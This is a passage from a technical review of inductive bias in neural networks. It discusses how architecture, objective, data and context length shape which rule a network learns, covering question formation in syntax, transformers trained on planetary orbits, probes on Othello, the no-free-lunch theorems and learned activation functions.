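None of the 50 networks learned the grammatical rule when the copied statements had no relative clause in the middle, or when there were no statements to copy. When every copied statement had a relative clause in the middle, the networks strongly favored the grammatical rule. Every network in all three groups scored 100% on familiar types of question.

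The copied statements don't show how to form a question, but a language model can predict their words better if it tracks their grammar. In "the newts who do see my yak do fly", the second "do" is plural because it agrees with "newts", although "yak" is nearer. A model that used only the nearest noun would predict "does". When no clause or phrase separates the subject from its verb, the nearest noun is usually enough to predict the verb's form.

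McCoy and colleagues had found a similar indirect effect when they trained a GRU on both tasks at once, using questions that clearly showed the grammatical rule. Its score on the tense task rose from 4% to 17%, and to 99% when the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries. They think the improvement came from agreement examples among the copied statements, not from learning to form questions.

Mixed data made the results less predictable. Qin and colleagues measured how much each network's accuracy on separating questions changed between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The networks whose accuracy settled all ended at 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures the random seed determined which. Others kept switching between the rules while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. Very different networks can therefore produce the same average of 75%. Murty and colleagues counted a run as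 successful if its accuracy eventually passed 80%, so a successful run may not have stayed above that level.

The results also depended on how many sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than five, networks applied the grammatical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule. Qin and colleagues suggest that late generalization happens when some of the data favor one rule and some favor the other, since networks trained on data that favored only one rule learned it without a long delay.

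### Larger models and ordinary text

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used more realistic training text that still lacked direct evidence for the rules being tested. Transformers trained on 10 to 100 million words scored between about 52% and 61% on question formation, where guessing gives 50%. Even with 100 million words, scores on questions with object relative clauses (such as "the boy that the dog saw") stayed close to chance. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as one of these models but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%. Its training text was also unfiltered, so it may have included direct evidence.

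Ordinary text often contains sentences that support only the hierarchical rule. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses a parser to remove them from Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese, so that the remaining training data is ambiguous. The 100,000 artificial examples in the question task are therefore an unusually hard test, and a network that fails it might still learn the right rule from real text.

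### Architecture, objective, data and training time

The architecture influences which rule a network learns. With the same data, objective and stopping rule, the GRU with location-based attention scored 78% on questions, while the LSTM with the same attention scored only 5%. A network with the right tree structure learned the grammatical rule even under conditions where the other networks usually failed to.

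But the early results with transformers are weak evidence of what transformers can learn. Transformers trained with a sequence-to-sequence objective failed even though the original training data contained statements with a relative clause in the middle. Those trained on language modelling failed in all 50 runs when such statements were missing, even after 300,000 steps. When they were trained on language modelling with those statements included, most of the improvement still came late in training. Each factor's effect depends on the others, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the error to the architecture.

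The objective and the data may interact because a sequence-to-sequence network can copy an auxiliary from the input without working out which noun it agrees with, while a language model has to predict the auxiliary the first time it appears. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because counting only output errors was sometimes enough. Training the same architectures with every combination of objective, data and training time would be a better test than comparing papers that changed several of these at once.

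### When a tree would give the wrong rule

An invented language could form questions by moving the first auxiliary. If the networks were trained on the same ambiguous examples in that language, the tree network would be wrong on about 99% of the questions that distinguish the two rules, and the LSTM without attention would be right on about 98%.

English has linear rules too. We choose between "a" and "an" by the first sound of the next word. "A car" and "an apple" fit this rule, but they also fit a rule that uses the first sound of the noun. A learner biased toward connecting articles with their nouns could learn the second rule and write "a old car".

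McCoy and colleagues checked whether their tree network could learn a linear rule. When the training data included questions that only move-first could explain, the network chose the first auxiliary 100% of the time. On the tense task, it learned to use the nearest noun with 99% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary GRU. The tree structure therefore created a preference that training data could override, and it would do harm mainly when the training sentences don't show which rule is right.

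## Planetary motion: accurate predictions without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. For a single planet, both descriptions give the same path, just as move-first and move-main give the same question for a simple sentence. A network that predicts orbits accurately could therefore have learned either description, or neither.

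### A transformer trained on simulated orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions either every week or every six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next entry in each record from all the earlier ones. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the discrete units that a transformer takes as input and produces as output.

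The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² (the share of the variation they account for) above 0.9999. Planets often move little between two records, so repeating the last position also gives an R² above 0.99. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this method's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

### The inductive bias probe

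To find out which rule produced these predictions, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, training it further on small new tasks. They cited the no-free-lunch theorem and reasoned that the functions a network learns from very few examples reveal its inductive bias. They call this test an inductive bias probe.

The probe needs a candidate theory that specifies a *state*, the information on which all the answers depend. In Newton's theory, the state of a star and a planet moving in a plane consists of six numbers: the two masses, the two coordinates of the relative position and the two of the relative velocity. A learner biased towards Newton's theory should give similar answers for two different histories that end in similar states.

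The probe is easiest to follow when there are only a few possible states. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 examples and collect its answers to new inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

- *Respecting state* measures how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer.
- *Distinguishing state* measures how often two inputs with different states get different answers.

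After rescaling, a score of 1 on either measure is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both measures are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but does not distinguish between states.

For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the six numbers that describe the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the fine-tuned networks with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The networks often gave similar answers for very different states, and their answers often differed when the states were nearly the same.

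One of the six numbers, the planet's own mass, has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network could barely infer it from the positions, while the oracle received it directly. However, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements together reveal the ratio of their masses. They made the probe easier as well by including two labelled points from every test trajectory in the fine-tuning data. The transformer's bias towards Newton's state was still weak, so the difficulty of inferring the mass explains at most part of the failure.

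### A different formula in every sample

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force for the planets of our solar system, using 1% of the true values as labels. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. The planets' masses can't explain this, because the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1.

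They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. To describe its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a search through many possible formulas for one that fits. They ran this on five samples of predictions, with m₁ as the planet's mass and m₂ as the star's:

| | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
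| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that looked up the two training examples with the most similar states.

The table is good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains five separate rules. Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. Although they call the samples different galaxies, each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A formula search on several samples of bad predictions can easily return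 several different formulas.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received an orbit with 450 positions and the force at ten of them. Most of the values they filled in were poor. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so the models also had to guess what they were predicting.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five architectures on two simpler problems. One was a walk along a line of five positions, where each step goes left, right or nowhere, and the other was the board game Othello. The input was a list of moves, and the state was the current position on the line or the current board. Two of the architectures, Mamba and Mamba-2, are newer designs that carry a memory from step to step, as recurrent networks do.

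After training on lists of moves, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores were much lower:

| | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
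| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer did worst on the line, perhaps because the other four architectures can store the current position and update it at each step. In Othello, no architecture was clearly best, so the weak bias towards the true state isn't unique to transformers.

The networks seem to have grouped states partly by which moves were legal. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict legal moves without telling those positions apart. In both problems, all five architectures distinguished states with the same legal moves less well than states with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on states with the same legal moves and 0.63 on states with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to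 reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

They also report that networks with better probe scores do better on new Othello tasks, such as working out which colour has more tiles, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network, which distinguished states almost perfectly but rarely gave the same answer twice for the same state. The correlations remain negative among the five trained networks. The probe may still measure a real bias, but these results don't show that a high score makes a network more useful.

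### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

Other researchers had recovered the law of gravity from orbits using a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer could recover the law with much more general assumptions. They made three changes to the set-up.

The first concerned the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own list of 768 numbers, which start at random values and change during training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but at the start of training their lists are no more alike than those of any other two bins. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

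Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well it had done so. The probe finds the weighted sum of the numbers in each list that best matches the bin's true coordinate. For the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best sums had an R² of about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues used these sums to draw a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds.

Experiments with sine waves showed that the number of bins mattered a great deal. With V bins and D training tokens, the unexplained share was approximately

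1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins therefore reduced it by about 60%, slightly more than doubling the data did. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped much less once the training set was large, and longer lists hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. They reason that the force depends on distance, but the probe examined only the lists at the network's input. Later layers could combine those lists in a more complicated way, as they partly acknowledge. The network could hardly have predicted positions so accurately if its later layers had no usable information about distance.

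### Continuous inputs and noisy histories

The simplest way to keep nearby positions close together is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors accumulate when the network predicts a long path, since it uses each prediction as an input for the next one. Bins partly correct small errors by rounding each prediction to a permitted value, but continuous predictions have no such correction.

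They studied this on a simpler dataset with one planet, a sun fixed at the centre and 100 positions per orbit. The network received the first 50 positions and generated the other 50. After training on exact positions, it often predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off into space.

The second change was to add random noise to all the past positions during training, while the network still had to predict the exact next position. A moderate amount worked best, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for orbits whose average radius was roughly 0.5 to 2. With the best noise level for continuous inputs and the best number of bins for tokens, the continuous version was more accurate at every training set size. Without noise, the continuous version could be less accurate than the token version when there was a lot of data, which may explain what Vafa and colleagues had found.

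This is feature noise, which led transformers to the wrong function in the experiments with flipped bits. But it helps here because the network's inputs are also inexact when it generates a path from its own earlier predictions. Tahmassebpur and colleagues likewise found that networks did best when the noise in training matched the noise in testing.

### Why two past positions can be enough

The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. Newton's theory gives a planet's acceleration, which is the second derivative of its position, so physicists call it a second-order law. If positions are a short time Δ apart, the next one is approximately

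next = 2 · (current) − (previous) + Δ² · (acceleration).

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. The acceleration depends only on the current position, so the formula needs just two past positions.

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is 1, and Δ = 0.2. Its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.9801, −0.1987). Continuing in a straight line at the same speed would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The force term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

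Limiting the context to two positions builds in a causal assumption, that earlier positions affect the next one only through the planet's current position and velocity. It is also a hard constraint. In Liu and colleagues' data the assumption is exactly right, but it depends on three features of those data:

- *Every sun pulls equally hard.* Vafa and colleagues used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Two planets with the same two past positions could then have different next positions, and at least one more position would be necessary to infer the star's mass.
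- *The steps are short.* Half of Vafa and colleagues' records used six-month steps, in which the Earth travels halfway around the sun, so the formula above is useless for it.
- *The positions are exact.* A bin is about 0.014 AU wide. In a week, gravity bends the Earth's path by about one bin. For a planet 30 AU from a star like the sun, the bend is about a thousandth of a bin, so a network would need a long history to detect it.

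A context of two would therefore not have worked on the original data. Liu and colleagues mention that they simplified the problem by using a single time interval, but using a single strength of gravity matters at least as much.

### Force with a short context, ellipses with a long one

Liu and colleagues trained continuous networks with different context lengths and applied linear probes to their internal layers. Some probes looked for the force and its two components. Others looked for the length and width of the ellipse and for a vector that points to the planet's closest approach to the sun. The R² values from the best layers were approximately:

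| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With context lengths in between, the results changed steadily from the first pattern to the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model, which calculates forces. They conclude that a long context produces a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

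The context affects what the networks represent, since the unexplained share of the variance changes by a factor of 50 to 100. But an R² of 0.9 is still high, so each network contains a lot of information about both the force and the ellipse. This is expected, because a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse when the sun's pull is known.

The short-context result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the network has only four input numbers and the force is a fixed function of two of them. Even a network with random weights might compute enough different functions of these inputs for a weighted sum of those functions to come close to the force. Running the same probes on untrained networks would show how much of the 0.999 comes from training.

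The short-context network also cannot rely on the simple formula everywhere. On the most elongated of the small orbits, the planet starts 0.1 from the sun with an acceleration of 100. With steps of 0.2, the force term is 4, which is 40 times the planet's distance from the sun. The network must do something more complicated there, even if the force can be read from its layers.

### Replies and replications

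Linear probing also gave a different result when *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment with a transformer of the same size. The probe was applied without changing the network. On 50 sets of new systems, its estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. Fine-tuning all the weights to predict the force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, gave a correlation of only 0.05.

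They argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to measure. In the units that changed most, information about speed and distance decreased, while information about mass remained. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. The star's mass is constant in data from our own solar system, but the formulas in the table came from fine-tuning on thousands of simulated systems whose stars had different masses.

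The linear probe didn't recover Newton's law exactly either. Its estimates were off by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression fit them with 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses.

Internò and colleagues show that the trained network contains approximate information about the force, but Vafa and colleagues show that further training on a small new task doesn't make good use of it. The second result is more relevant to inductive bias. The first is a reason not to claim that the network contains nothing like a force, and it is further evidence that the poor map of the tokens did not make learning impossible.

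Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a similar transformer, again with 7,000 bins, on 100,000 orbits, and then fine-tuned it with 25 force labels per orbit. The direction of the predicted force had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 to the true direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. This supports Vafa and colleagues' result, although the network was also much worse at predicting orbits than theirs, perhaps because it trained on a hundredth as many.

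The best of nine versions scored 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and had an extra training task that linked each planet's movement to the change in the network's internal representation of that planet. This score comes from a single random start.

In a separate comparison, Christou and colleagues also trained the network to report angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its predicted paths from 1.08 to 0.14 AU² over three random starts. Constant angular momentum is equivalent to Kepler's second law, which says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The network can therefore use it to predict orbits better without representing a force.

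### Is the ellipse the wrong rule?

The network with the long context predicted orbits more accurately than the one with the short context. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the long-context network's greater robustness to noise. If each of two positions has an error of 0.1 and they are 0.2 time units apart, the estimated velocity has an error of about 0.7, while a planet at radius 1 moves at a speed of only 1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of this error. So the noise that made continuous inputs work also makes a long context more useful.

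The ellipse is also a true description of all these orbits. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet around a fixed sun, which always gives an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues calculated each planet's path from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another, so a network that applied Newton's law to every pair of bodies would have made slightly wrong predictions on their data. The ellipse rule always agrees with Newton's law for a planet that orbits a single star on its own, so it isn't a wrong rule there.

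In an accompanying essay, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu accepts this. He argues that several theories can fit the same data equally well, and that the ellipse is as valid a model of these orbits as the force. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, however, describes the long-context strategy as accurate but not faithful to the true mechanism. Liu's view fits the evidence better, because the experiments show that context length affects which of two correct descriptions the network represents more precisely. They don't show that a long context leads to errors on these orbits.

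Liu points out that Newton's laws apply to chaotic motion, but extrapolating a geometric curve doesn't work there, so training on more varied systems should favour learning the force. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) offers weak support for using short contexts. It tested a transformer on the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave chaotically. The transformer reproduced the true period in 73.7% of cases when it used the last four states, and in 24.5% when it used 255. But 255 states were far more than it had handled in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length.

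### Tests that would separate the two rules

The two rules would give different predictions if there were a third body. Suppose the first planet is at a distance of 1 from the sun, and a second planet with 1% of the sun's mass passes 0.1 away from it. The second planet then pulls on the first as hard as the sun does, and with time steps of 0.2 it shifts the first planet's next position by about 0.04. The force rule can account for this shift by adding the two pulls, while a prediction from the old ellipse would leave it out.

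This test wouldn't give a fair comparison of the existing networks. Liu and colleagues' network has no input for a second planet, and Vafa and colleagues' training data contain many planets that have no effect on one another. Christou and colleagues tested their networks on systems with several planets, but they built those systems by combining independent orbits. A fairer test would give networks of each context length an input for a second planet, fine-tune them on a few systems in which the planets attract one another, and compare how many examples each network needs.

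A sudden push to the planet would test the long-context network without requiring any new kind of input. The push puts the planet on a new ellipse. A rule that uses two positions is right again as soon as both come from after the push, while a rule that fits one ellipse to the whole history keeps making errors for much longer. If the long-context network recovered at once, it would be relying mainly on recent positions.

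To find out whether a network uses its internal representation of force, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the prediction changes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that a successful linear probe is only correlational evidence, and tests its own probes by replacing the information they found. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports such a test on a transformer that predicts taxi routes. Changing the network's representation of the taxi's position to another intersection made it predict the right move from there in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when the change used random intersections.

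With the same method, doubling the internal force in the circular-orbit example should move the network's predicted position about 0.04 closer to the sun. If the predicted position didn't move, the network would contain the force without using it. In the long-context network, changing the internal ellipse should move the predicted position onto the new ellipse.

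## When the same bias helps and when it hurts

A context of two past positions worked for Liu and colleagues' orbits, where every sun has the same mass, but it would have failed if the suns' masses had varied. The bias would have been the same, and only the process behind the data would have changed. We can compare the seven cases in the same way.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Target rule | Learned rule | Could the network represent the target? | What tipped the choice | What corrected it |
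|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete inputs | x₁x₂ | x₁ | Yes | Preference for low degree, with x₂ frozen in training | Examples in which x₂ varies |
| Randomly flipped inputs | 1 if three or four of eight bits are 1 | Close to: 1 if two, three or four are | Yes, at least closely | Slightly fewer errors on noisy inputs, probably with a preference for low sensitivity | A reward for sensitivity |
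| Noisy causes | The bird | Partly the background | Yes | A background that was less noisy or easier to extract | Clearer birds, or frozen pretrained features |
| Mismatched symmetry | 6 or 9 | One answer for an image and all its rotated copies | No | The built-in symmetry | Removing the constraint |
| Unneeded graphs | Sum over the nodes | Sum weighted by number of neighbours | Yes, with separate self weights | Faster growth of the neighbour weights | Irregular training graphs, or no edges |
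| Sentence structure | Move the main auxiliary | Move the first auxiliary | Yes | Objective, copied sentences and early stopping | Language modelling on suitable sentences, with longer training |
| Planetary motion | Force from masses and distance | An ellipse, or no consistent law | Approximately | Coordinates as tokens, long context | Continuous noisy inputs and a short context |

The correction for incomplete inputs follows from the mathematics, and experiments support most of the other corrections. Planetary motion fits the table least well, because an ellipse also correctly describes those orbits.

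Only the mismatched symmetry made the target impossible to represent. More data of the same kind would not have helped with that, the frozen bit or the flipped bits. In each case, we can imagine a target for which the learned rule would have been right.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this observation. If every possible way of labelling a finite set of inputs with 0 or 1 is equally likely, a learner that has seen the labels of some inputs will have an average accuracy of exactly 50% on the rest, whatever method it uses. This is because half of the labellings that fit the examples give any particular unseen input the label 1, as in the first section's ten-bit example.

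The theorem also covers learners that choose their own method. *Cross-validation* means holding back parts of the data in turn and choosing the algorithm that predicts them best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist who does this is also acting as a learning algorithm. Choosing the algorithm with the worst held-out score would therefore do as well as choosing the one with the best, when performance is averaged over all labellings.

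In a second version, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* attributes to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly on but that another learner solves perfectly. This version doesn't average over labellings.

The first version depends on treating all labellings as equally likely, and almost all labellings have no pattern. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them can be produced by a computer program that is k or more bits shorter than the list of labels. For a function of ten bits, which has 1,024 labels, at most two labellings in a million can be produced by a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the list.

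Real datasets are more structured than random ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* uses trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets far more than would be possible with random labels. It also reports that language models with random weights already favor simple number sequences. Finally, it applies convolutional networks designed for images to tables of data, such as records of airline delays, rearranged as pictures. It derives guarantees that these networks will generalize, even though the tables have no spatial structure.

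Suppose the labels in our two-bit example come from OR in 90% of problems and from XOR in the rest. A learner that prefers low sensitivity will be right about the missing input 90% of the time, and one that prefers high sensitivity will be right 10% of the time. The two would do equally well only if OR and XOR were equally common.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the theorem that no general-purpose learner can work. It doesn't help much with the seven cases, because both candidate rules are usually simple. The description of the product x₁x₂ is barely longer than that of x₁, and either rule for forming questions fits in one sentence. We can't tell which of two simple rules produced the labels just from knowing that the world is mostly simple. The paper also distinguishes learning problems on which a learner generalizes poorly from failures on inputs outside the training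 distribution, and its evidence is about the learning problems.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) offers another reply. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that receives only data, but many standard algorithms also need a model from the user, and we can justify them relative to that model. For instance, if a label doesn't depend on a graph's edges, we are justified in deleting them. We have to check separately whether the label depends on the edges.

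### A constraint that suits addition but not permutations

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested one constraint on several kinds of arithmetic. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position, and each layer adds to it. Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 before and after each layer's update, so the network could store information only in the vector's direction. Yildirim also applied a similar limit to the outputs.

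Directions are a natural code for addition modulo 113. The numbers go round in a circle like the hours on a clock, and adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles. Multiplication modulo 113 has nearly the same structure. The third task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two usually matters. The networks trained on 30% of all pairs, and Yildirim tested them on the rest:

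| Task | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10 of 10 runs, after 54,160 epochs on average | 10 of 10, after 2,480 |
| Multiplication (time to reach 95%) | 10 of 10, after 28,220 | 10 of 10, after 2,200 |
| Permutations | 8 of 10, after 39,900 | 0 of 10 within 100,000 |

With a higher learning rate, the average times for addition fell to 7,800 and 820 epochs (passes through the training data), so the advantage shrank from about 22-fold to about 10-fold.

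On permutations, the constrained networks fit every training pair but scored close to chance on new ones. They had memorized the pairs, which an ordinary held-out test can detect. Yildirim claims only that the constrained networks failed under these training conditions, not that the constraint makes the task impossible. The experiment shows that the constraint's effect depends on the task. It doesn't show that the effect differs because order matters for permutations, since permutations also differ from modular arithmetic in other ways.

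Yildirim also tried fixing the attention weights at one third for each of the three input tokens. This removed the delay on addition in all ten runs of the ordinary network. The paper describes the change as forcing the network to ignore order, but ordinary networks with fixed attention still reached about 99% on permutations. A network that ignored order could be right on at most 53% of all pairs of permutations, because only 840 of the 14,400 pairs give the same result in both orders. The networks must have had some other information about order, probably from position codes.

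### Learned activation functions

Teney and colleagues (2025) examined the bias toward simple functions that ReLU gives a network. They replaced ReLU with a curve made of about 50 straight segments and shaped it in an outer training loop. In each round, they trained a network from new random weights with the current curve, measured its error on held-out data, and adjusted the curve to reduce that error. They then kept the finished curve fixed while training new networks.

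The researchers measured a network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training input to another and adding up how much the output rose and fell along the way. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3.

When the task was to sort images into classes, the best learned curves were almost the same as GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and they hardly improved accuracy. Teney and colleagues then kept the same images and classes but had networks output the class number as a single quantity, such as the value of a handwritten digit. On this task, the learned curves did clearly better, and networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate.

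Learned activation functions also helped on tabular data, closing the gap between fully connected networks and decision trees across 16 datasets. The best level of complexity varied, however, and ReLU did well on some datasets. For addition modulo 27, the learned function resembled a sine wave, and the network learned about ten times faster.

They also trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which gave the label. With ReLU, the networks relied on the digit, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Teney and colleagues then learned one curve for each part, using held-out images in which only that part gave the label, so the information about which part to use came from those images. Each curve made the networks rely more on its part, but with enough training they came to rely mainly on the digit again.

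In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to transformers. A design tuned for adding four-digit numbers learned that task two to three times faster than a standard transformer. But many tuned designs did worse than the standard one on other tasks, such as copying a sequence or checking whether parentheses balance.

Curves did transfer well among the 22 arithmetic tasks in the 2025 study, probably because those tasks were much alike, each applying one operation to two numbers. Curves tuned to a single task averaged 54.0% accuracy over all 22, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, and a curve tuned to all of them at once averaged 61.5%.

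### Language, code and mathematics

Language models learn from a mixture of text, code and mathematics, usually with one architecture for everything. Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 6,000 small models to test whether different parts of this mixture benefit from different biases (*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, 2026). They tuned two curves to one dataset, froze them, and used them in new models trained on the same dataset or a different one. They carried over only the 128 numbers that define the curves.

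On all seven datasets, curves tuned to the dataset itself improved the results. Curves tuned to Wikipedia or to Java code also worked well on most of the other text and code. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard functions on language and code, but curves tuned to language did about as well as the standard functions on mathematics.

To check whether the curves had adapted only to word frequencies, the researchers tuned some on scrambled sequences, which have the same tokens in random order. These curves worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have depended on structure in the data.

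Tuned curves helped only slightly when training could change the whole network. They raised the accuracy of four-layer models on mathematics questions from 86.2% to 87.0%. When training could change only the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) and everything else kept its random starting values, tuned curves raised accuracy from 22.3% to 39.5%. Training therefore seems to make up for most of a poor match if it can adjust all the weights. The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, and we don't know whether the benefit would persist in much larger ones.

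These results are compatible with the argument that one learner can handle many kinds of real data. The standard transformer did reasonably well on every dataset, though a tuned version did better on each.

### Two rules for the same pictures

In an earlier study, *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, while keeping the pictures almost the same. They colored one pixel near the top left corner of each picture pink and used its position to determine the label. Convolutional and fully connected networks could both learn this rule perfectly, but the fully connected ones needed far fewer examples.

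They then replaced some of the labels with the kind of object in the photograph, which is a rule that suits convolutional networks. Accuracy on the pink-pixel rule was:

| Labels replaced by the object | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |

When the object was the target and 20% of the labels were random, the ranking reversed, with a convolutional network reaching 84.4% and a fully connected one 51.8%.

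Li and colleagues call the match between a network and a target "alignment". To measure it, they split the target into steps, assign each step to a part of the network, and count how many examples each part needs to learn its step. The largest count is the measure of alignment, and a lower number means a better match.

Li and colleagues conclude that better-aligned networks are more robust to wrong labels, but this depends on how we measure robustness. With 80% random labels on the original photographs, the fully connected network had the higher test accuracy, 32.5% against 27.3%. Li and colleagues instead measure robustness by fitting a linear model to each network's hidden features, using clean labels for 10% of the data. By this measure, the convolutional networks did better at most noise levels. A well-aligned network therefore helps most when some clean labels are available.

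### Causal fit as a checkable claim

To say that a bias helps when it matches the task explains little unless we can say what a match is. We can make the idea more precise by asking three questions about a target rule:

- **Dependence:** which inputs can change the output?
- **Range:** how far away, in a sequence, a picture or a graph, can an input be and still matter?
- **Invariance:** which transformations leave the output unchanged?

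An architecture fits the causal structure of a task to the extent that the functions it favors respond to changes in the input as the target does. We can check how a trained network responds by changing its inputs. Rewiring a graph tests whether the output depends on the edges, and adding words between a subject and its verb tests the distance over which the network applies an agreement rule. To find out how the target responds, we need either to experiment on the real process or to know how the labels arise.

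Invariance explains the reversal in the study of noisy labels. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted, but the shift moves the pink pixel, which changes the label under the pixel rule. A convolutional network's shift symmetry therefore makes the object rule easier to learn and the pixel rule harder.

Whether a network's bias helps often depends on how it combines its inputs, not just on which inputs it uses. Li and colleagues also trained graph networks to find the largest node feature, which doesn't depend on the edges, after replacing many labels with the largest number of neighbours any node had. They again fit a model to the hidden features using clean labels. This cut the error about tenfold for a network that ignored the edges and about a thousandfold for one that took the maximum over each node's neighbours, but hardly at all for one that summed over them.

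The three questions also can't separate every pair of rules. OR and XOR depend on the same two bits and ignore their order, and the two functions in the flipped-bit trap depend on the same eight bits and ignore their order too. Causal fit therefore explains graphs, symmetries and by-products better than it explains the flipped-bit trap, where we also need to compare sensitivity and the error on noisy inputs.

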